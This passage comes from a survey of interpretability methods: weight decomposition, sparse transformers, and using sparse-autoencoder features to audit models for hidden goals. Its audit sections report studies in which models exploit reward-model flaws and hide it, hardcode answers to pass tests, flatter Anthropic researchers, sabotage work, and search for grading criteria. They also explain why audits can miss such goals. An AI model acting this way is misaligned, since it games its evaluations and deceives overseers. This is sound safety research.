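But the demands do prevent one way that SAEs fragment a circle. Suppose a matrix copies the circle's plane unchanged, and we try to split the matrix into twenty parts, each of which alone handles inputs along one of twenty directions. Part 3 would have to be inactive on inputs along directions 1 and 2, so its reading direction would have to be perpendicular to both, and the only such vector in a plane is the zero vector. The matrix therefore allows at most two parts that each handle a direction alone, whereas an SAE can split the circle into as many pieces as its dictionary has room for.

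The answer changes if the plane feeds seven neurons, each with a threshold that only one weekday exceeds. An input below the threshold has no effect, so the part belonging to the Tuesday neuron is idle on the other six days, and seven parts would be a correct description. The correct description of the weekdays, as one plane or seven detectors, would therefore depend on how the model uses them. In real models the separation would be less clean, because superposition makes idle parts only approximately idle.

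### Cost and outside tests

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, tested the adversarial method, transcoders and their own method on one MLP matrix in GPT-2 small. To compare circuits fairly, they required the methods' effects on the model's prediction loss to be within 0.001 of one another. The adversarial method, which trains on the model's final output, never met this requirement during a run of 1.6 billion tokens, but a variant they trained to match the matrix's own output met it after 4.2 million.

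These results come from a competitor, whose description of the training includes the predicted importances and a penalty on them but no adversary. The competitor also replaced only a single matrix, while the original method can decompose a whole model at once. The results are therefore better evidence that the method takes a lot of compute and is hard to run than that its parts are wrong.

Their own method approximates W by a product AB in which most entries of both matrices are zero. Each column of A and the matching row of B form a rank-one part that reads and writes only a few coordinates. With 16,384 tokens of text, the method raised GPT-2's loss by 0.0009. Its circuits for four simple tasks used fewer connections than the alternatives. It also worked on a single matrix in Qwen3.5-27B.

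The method is fast, but AB doesn't equal W. When Yan and colleagues made the factors sparser, the loss on ordinary text rose by only about 0.008, but the difference between AB and W was 41.5% of W's size. Most of that difference must lie in directions that ordinary text rarely uses. A version fitted to the weights alone came closer to W but did worse on text. A small rise in prediction loss is therefore as weak a guarantee for weight parts as for an activation dictionary, which is a good reason to require that the parts add up to the weights.

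Yan and colleagues also tried editing GPT-2 by hand. For the prompt "The opposite of up is", they used the reading direction of one of their parts to push the model towards "down" and away from "left". This raised the odds of "down" over "left" by about 24% and barely affected seven unrelated prompts. The edit did better than one using a randomly chosen part, but an edit using the prompt's own activation, without any decomposition, had a still better balance of effect and side effects. Being able to edit a part cleanly is useful, but the decomposition wasn't needed to change one answer to one prompt.

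#### Decomposing only what one needs

Decomposing only some of a model's computation takes less compute. In July 2026, Vigouroux and Sharkey, in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, proposed a version that looks only for the parts a model uses on chosen inputs, which can be a single prompt or a large subtask. One additional high-rank part handles all other text. They don't try to interpret this part, but it keeps the sum of all the parts equal to the model's weights. On small language models, repeated runs of the method recovered the same circuits. They also extracted from a four-block transformer a submodel that handles only CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages.

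This suits a researcher who already has a behaviour in mind, but it is less useful for finding unknown behaviours because anything the chosen inputs don't trigger stays in the uninterpreted part.

#### Dependence on the data

The full methods have a milder form of the same problem. In Filan and Sharkey's example of a car, the brakes count as a mechanism separate from the engine only if the data includes some driving with braking and some without. The methods may group things that always operate together, such as the steering and the speedometer, into a single part.

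The parts of a weight decomposition have to add up to the original weights, so it can't leave out a rare mechanism the way an SAE can. But it can leave a rare mechanism mixed up with others. If the training text never triggers a mechanism, nothing in the training favours separating it.

#### Parts that interact

The parts of a matrix add up exactly to the whole, but the nonlinear function that follows isn't additive. Suppose two parts each add 0.6 to the input x of a neuron that computes ReLU(x − 1). The neuron outputs 0.2 with both parts and 0 with only one. Removing either part removes the full 0.2, so their separate effects add up to 0.4, twice the neuron's output. Yan and colleagues found broad interactions of this kind between parts of the matrix before GPT-2's nonlinear function. The contributions from parts of the matrix after it were nearly uncorrelated, apart from a small group.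 A list of weight parts can therefore omit how they combine, just as a list of features can.

### Training models to have readable weights

Another approach is to train a model whose weights need less splitting than an ordinary model's. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this with small transformers trained on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron could read from and write to very few places.

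They then searched for the smallest part of the model, or circuit, that could do each of 20 simple tasks with everything else held at its average value. At the same task loss, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well.

One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections:

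1. The first MLP writes two signals at the opening mark. One is positive for either kind of mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A head in a later layer uses the first signal as its key, so the last token attends to the opening mark.
3. The same head uses the second signal as its value, so it copies the kind of mark to the last token, where the model predicts a match.

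The circuit shows why the head attends where it does, a step that attribution graphs with fixed attention patterns leave out. The components have 41 connections to the whole network, and the task uses 9 of them, so it might be possible to find this circuit without knowing the task in advance.

A second circuit determines whether the model is inside a nested list. It detects opening brackets and averages the signal over all the tokens so far. Two brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 50 tokens they give only 0.04. This led to the correct prediction that the model would stop recognizing that it is in a nested list when the list is long. Ordinary models of similar ability fail in the same way, which suggests that the sparse model's method isn't entirely different from theirs.

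#### Single weights

If sparse training works, individual weights should be easier to explain. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, removed one weight at a time and had a language model write a short rule for when the removal affects the predictions, such as near words like "shouted". They then put the weight back only where the rule applied. A rule passed if this undid at least 75% of the damage and putting the weight back everywhere else undid at most 25%. The rule also had to apply to no more than half the text and still work on new samples.

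By this test, 15% of the nonzero weights in one of OpenAI's sparse models had a reliable rule, as did 9.6% in another group's sparse model, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary models. Most nonzero weights failed even in the sparse models, and a rule for when a weight matters doesn't explain what the weight does. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim see one advantage in studying raw weights rather than the parts found by parameter decomposition, since those parts may reflect the objective used to find them instead of the model.

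#### Circuits the pruning invented

That question does arise for the circuits, because an optimiser chooses which nodes to keep. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* repeated much of the OpenAI work on models trained on simple stories and mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits. It then tested a nonsense task, in which the next word should be "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The optimiser found a circuit with about 30 nodes that was over 95% accurate. The real task of choosing "he" or "she" needed about 10 nodes.

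Circuits for real tasks could also be wrong. In one circuit, an attention head spread its attention evenly over the text, while in the full model the same head attended directly to the name. Another task used sentences with two people, and the search used only pairs of opposite gender. When both people had the same gender, the full model still got 81% right, but many of the circuits failed almost completely. Those circuits used a different rule that happened to work on the search examples.

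These experiments removed nodes by setting them to zero, which gave smaller circuits than OpenAI's method of replacing them with their averages and may have worsened the problem. The author attributes the problem to the search for circuits, not to sparse training itself. The commenter advised testing such circuits with random or adversarial removals, and reported the same problem in graphs built from parameter decomposition when researchers prune them by deleting nodes completely.

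#### Larger sparse models

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and they don't expect sparse models to match frontier models. Instead, they tried to link a sparse model to an ordinary one by training the two to match at each layer through maps between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used the map to apply that change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A second example, about whether a line of code should end in a colon, worked less well.

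Progress in training larger sparse models has been slow since then. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still describes training beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights as difficult and costly. Yan and colleagues trained a sparse model with GPT-2 small's dimensions and about 27 million nonzero weights in its layers. On two of four tasks, removing the circuits they found did little or no harm to performance, so those circuits weren't necessary. However, this model kept nearly a third of its weights, far more than OpenAI's sparsest models. The search also considered only MLP neurons, although one of the two tasks, working out who receives a drink, depends heavily on attention in ordinary models.

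### Whether there is one true set of mechanisms

All of these methods rely on the assumption that a network has one particular set of mechanisms. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to try every possibility. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed whether exactly one of two inputs was true. The researchers found many subnetworks that did the task perfectly, several consistent interpretations of the same subnetwork, and more than one algorithm that passed every swap test. They didn't apply the four demands of parameter decomposition, which might rule out some of these explanations. But the two ways of splitting the bear matrix suggest that some ambiguity would remain.

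Larger models have a similar problem. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) examined Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and found that searches on varied inputs return circuits that look different but are interchangeable. A researcher who found different circuits for two kinds of input might therefore wrongly conclude that the model processes them differently.

Sometimes the answer is unique, at least at a coarse level. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) reports an exhaustive search over the 144 attention heads in each of six language models for the smallest set sufficient for a task. GPT-2 small needed three heads. The other models each needed two, and only one of the 10,296 possible pairs was sufficient. All six models were about 99% accurate, so two networks can behave alike and still differ inside. Several incompatible explanations of a single network might be an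 objection to looking for mechanisms, but differences between networks are not.

Sharkey told Filan that he hadn't decided whether a trained network has a true decomposition. Even when someone designs a network by hand, another person could describe it correctly using more parts or more complicated ones, and the designer could object only that this description is longer. If the best decomposition is the shortest accurate one, the choice still depends on how much error to allow and how to weigh the number of parts against their complexity. Sharkey expects a range of reasonable trade-offs rather than a single optimum.

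Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation could be required only to predict the network's behaviour or allow people to control it, without having to be unique. Two decompositions could then both be acceptable as long as they predict the same results for the interventions someone plans to make. If their predictions differ, running the intervention on the original network would show which decomposition to trust for that purpose.

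## What an incomplete feature list can still show in a model audit

An auditor who suspects that a model has an unwanted goal can run the model on chosen prompts, list the active dictionary features and look for suspicious ones. If the auditor finds a feature for misleading users, and suppressing it makes the model honest, that finding stands even if the dictionary lacks thousands of other features. But if the auditor finds nothing suspicious, the model could still have the goal, represented by something the dictionary leaves out.

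### Positive and negative findings

To support a positive finding, an auditor has to intervene on a feature and show that the model's behaviour changes more than it does under equally strong interventions on random features. An alarming label is not enough, because a feature for deception may be active only because the input is a story about a con artist.

A negative finding goes from "we found no feature for this goal" to "the model doesn't have this goal". It needs four premises:

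1. The dictionary has features for whatever produces the behaviour. It may have none for a rare mechanism, because omitting one barely affects the average scores. A larger dictionary may not solve this. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) reports that larger SAEs may use some of their extra features for narrower, combined concepts instead of ones that smaller SAEs missed.
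2. The auditor's prompts activate those features. A goal that affects only conversations with one company's staff may leave no trace on general questions.
3. The labels are good enough for the auditor to recognise what they have found. In the spelling example, the information about the first letter was in a feature for the word "short".
4. The behaviour doesn't depend on something outside the list, such as where an attention head looks or what the reconstruction error contains.

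If each premise had an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, all four would be true only 41% of the time.

### The hidden-objective exercise

In Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues tested whether auditors could find an objective that other researchers had planted in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The objective was to do whatever the model believed was favoured by reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. The researchers invented 52 flaws in reward models, such as giving high scores to any recipe containing chocolate. They taught the model about all 52 through made-up documents and trained it to exploit 47. It then exploited the other five as well, which showed that it had learned the objective. They also trained it not to admit having the objective.

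Four teams investigated the model without knowing any of this. To succeed, a team had to explain the cause of the odd behaviour and list the 52 flaws. Three teams had a sample of the training data, and all three succeeded after finding the small set of documents that described the flaws. The fourth team, which had no training data, failed. The teams' methods included chatting with the model, writing the start of its answers for it and searching SAE features.

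The best-performing team needed only 90 minutes of one researcher's time to find the documents. The researcher gave the model sentences such as "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the active features. One of them activated most strongly on training passages about flaws in reward models. An ordinary search of the training data for text similar in meaning to the quoted sentence found the documents equally well, so the features may not have revealed knowledge that the model was concealing, although they first appeared to.

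The features were more useful for explaining why the model put chocolate in an omelette. Searching the training data for similar text finds only more recipes, but the features active while the model wrote the recipe included some for flaws in reward models. Switching these on and off showed that they were responsible for the chocolate. This positive finding doesn't require a complete dictionary.

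The training documents described the objective in plain words, which favoured features in this exercise because the dictionary was likely to have recognisable ones for that objective. If a model picks up a goal through trial and error, there might be no training documents that describe it. Anthropic concluded that the work didn't show whether interpretability helps audits in practice.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. AI agents with these descriptions beat the baselines at auditing a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed without that model's training data. The descriptions don't come from a fixed list of features, but they can contain invented details.

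### Features in system cards

Anthropic has also used features to examine its own models before release. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (September 2025) examines whether the model behaved well in safety tests partly because it recognised them as tests. Researchers trained an SAE on the model's middle layer and compared feature strengths in an early version with those in the final one. On scenarios designed to tempt the model into misbehaving, features for fake, fictional or machine-generated content were among those that strengthened most.

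They then steered the model away from 14 directions, one at a time. Ten were SAE features and four came from pairs of contrasting prompts. Without steering, the model misbehaved on none of 100 test prompts. Steering against some of the directions raised the misbehaviour rate, to 8–9% at most, while steering against ten random features never caused misbehaviour. In longer simulated conversations, suppressing the feature for fake or suspicious content increased several kinds of concerning behaviour.

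This is good evidence that some of these features affect behaviour, but not that they fully explain it, because without steering they only weakly predicted which runs of an earlier version would go wrong. The effect of steering also depended on the test, and it caused no misbehaviour in scenarios about financial crime.

The same system card reports that the comparison revealed no features for deception or secrecy, though Anthropic calls the experiments "far from airtight". The SAE covered only one layer. The comparison also ranked features by how much their average strength had changed, so it could have missed a deception feature that was just as active in the early version, or one that was active on only a few tokens.

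The April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes how Anthropic used features to monitor transcripts from training. Researchers chose features for concepts such as deception and unsafe behaviour, and flagged transcripts where one of these features was unusually strong. They discarded groups of transcripts in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction, then examined the most worrying groups by hand. In one transcript they found this way, the model was searching its files for the criteria that would be used to grade it.

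The interventions on this model show why testing a feature at a single strength can mislead. In one case, suppressing a feature for unsafe and risky code made the model less likely to take an unauthorised action. Amplifying it did too, because the model more often refused the task as unsafe. In some other cases, moderate amplification made misbehaviour more common and stronger amplification made it rarer. An auditor who tried only the strongest setting could conclude that the feature prevents misbehaviour.

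The negative finding in another transcript is more convincing. The model wrote a database search that was too broad, and the results included an answer it wasn't supposed to see. No worrying features were active while it wrote the search, which Anthropic took as a sign that the overly broad search was an accident. Features for cheating became active as soon as the answer appeared. The dictionary therefore had relevant features that could respond to this kind of text, so their earlier inactivity is more informative.

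### Known concepts and unknown ones

If auditors already know what they are looking for, a simpler tool than a sparse autoencoder (SAE) may work better. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared probes trained on SAE features with probes and other classifiers trained on the original activations of Gemma 2 9B. They used 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a headline had appeared on a front page. To imitate a real choice of tools, they picked the best method for each task on one set of examples and scored it on another. Adding SAE probes to the options slightly lowered the average score. SAE probes also gave no overall advantage when examples were scarce, when one answer was much more common than the other or when some of the training labels were wrong.

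Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) calculates its features from the activation, so the features can't contain information about a concept that the activation lacks, and they may lose some. They also describe a comparison by Wu and colleagues on 500 concepts, in which four simpler methods, including prompting a language model, detected concepts better than SAEs did. After results like these, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced it would give SAE research lower priority.

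But Peng and colleagues argue that these tests don't measure what dictionaries are best at. Someone must name a concept before training a probe for it, whereas a dictionary provides a list of candidates that may include an answer nobody could have named in advance. The chocolate omelette is an example, since few people investigating a recipe would think of training a probe for flaws in reward models. This is a strong argument for using dictionaries to discover what a model contains, but it offers little support for concluding that something is absent, because even the best tool for finding unexpected concepts may miss most of them.

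Anthropic's interpretability team has also moved away from trying to explain models completely. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team now concentrates on uses such as detecting misbehaviour that isn't disclosed in a model's output and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. Both can be useful without a complete list of features.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, tested discovery more directly. They planted 14 hidden behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3 70B, using two ways of teaching each behaviour and two ways of training the model not to admit to it, which gave 56 models. An AI agent investigated each model and submitted ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. Using only ordinary chat, the agent's guesses included the right answer in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which had another model write many varied openings for the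 audited model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model.

SAE features did help in one case. Some models were sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws. On one of these models, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with an SAE. The SAE's features for AI governance and criticism of government gave the agent topics to ask about. Three other tools did better, with 14 or 15 successes each.

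The failures show how a negative finding can rest on false premises. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. The SAE listed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agents responded with general questions about coding and missed the cheating. Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. The SAE tool collected features on 50 general prompts, which may never have triggered this behaviour, and none of the tools for examining the model's internals helped to find it. Goodfire had also released the SAE for the original Llama model, so it may have lacked features for anything the extra training created.

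A more capable investigator might get more out of the same features. But Peng and colleagues expect dictionaries to be most useful when investigators don't know what they're looking for, as these agents didn't, so the weak results count against that defence. Auditors can also search for unknown behaviours without training a dictionary. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared each neuron in a retrained model with the same neuron in the original and found that this helps an auditor identify hidden behaviours.

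### Estimating what an audit would miss

An auditor can't list the features that a dictionary lacks, but several tests can indicate how much it misses.

#### Errors on a particular behaviour

An auditor can measure how much of the variance a dictionary leaves unexplained on only the prompts that produce the behaviour in question. A dictionary that leaves 10% unexplained on ordinary text might leave 40% on these prompts. The auditor can also replace the activation x with its reconstruction x̂ and check whether the behaviour remains. If it disappears, the reconstruction has probably lost information the behaviour depends on. If it remains, the features at that layer carry enough information to produce it, although their labels may still be misleading.

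Attribution graphs already do part of this for single prompts by showing errors as separate nodes. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic checked that the SAE's reconstruction error stayed stable between versions of the model, which is useful but doesn't give the error for each behaviour. The test also works only for behaviours the auditor can get the model to produce, so it can't directly measure what a dictionary misses about an unknown goal.

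#### Planted behaviours

Researchers can avoid that problem by planting behaviours and counting how many an auditor finds. *AuditBench* used this method to test dictionaries and other tools. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) used it to test a whole audit, without dictionaries, in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work without hiding it, and added two harmless versions. A human auditor working with an AI agent correctly identified all five within two hours.

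The agent's overall report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Individual transcripts contained clear evidence against the other two, but the agent hid it by combining thousands of transcripts. The human found it by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores. Three successes are too few to establish a high detection rate, because an audit that catches only 37% of saboteurs would still catch all three about 5% of the time.

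With an estimate of the detection rate, one can calculate how much a negative finding is worth. If the chance that a model has a hidden behaviour is p before the audit, and the audit detects such behaviours at a rate d and never raises a false alarm, the chance after finding nothing is

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

In *AuditBench*, the agent found the behaviour in 51.3% of runs on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest, averaged over all the tools. If the probability that a model has the behaviour is 10% before the audit, finding nothing would lower it to 5.1% at the first rate but only to 8.0% at the second.

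Either figure could be too optimistic for a real audit. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that behaviours added by narrow training may be easier to find than those that develop more diffusely. A detection rate is therefore informative only if the planted behaviours resemble those the auditor worries about, and nobody knows which method of planting produces the closest match.

#### Unfamiliar inputs

An auditor should also repeat the search on text unlike the dictionary's training data. For eight of their tasks, Kantamneni and colleagues trained probes on one kind of text and tested them on another, such as text in a different language. Probes built on SAE features often did worse than probes on the original activations. One of the clearest failures was a probe for the phrase "living room". If a feature for an unwanted goal worked equally poorly in another language, an auditor who searched only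 in English could miss the goal in that language. The alignment tests for Claude Sonnet 4.5 included no images or non-English conversations, so they give little reason to rule out problems in either.
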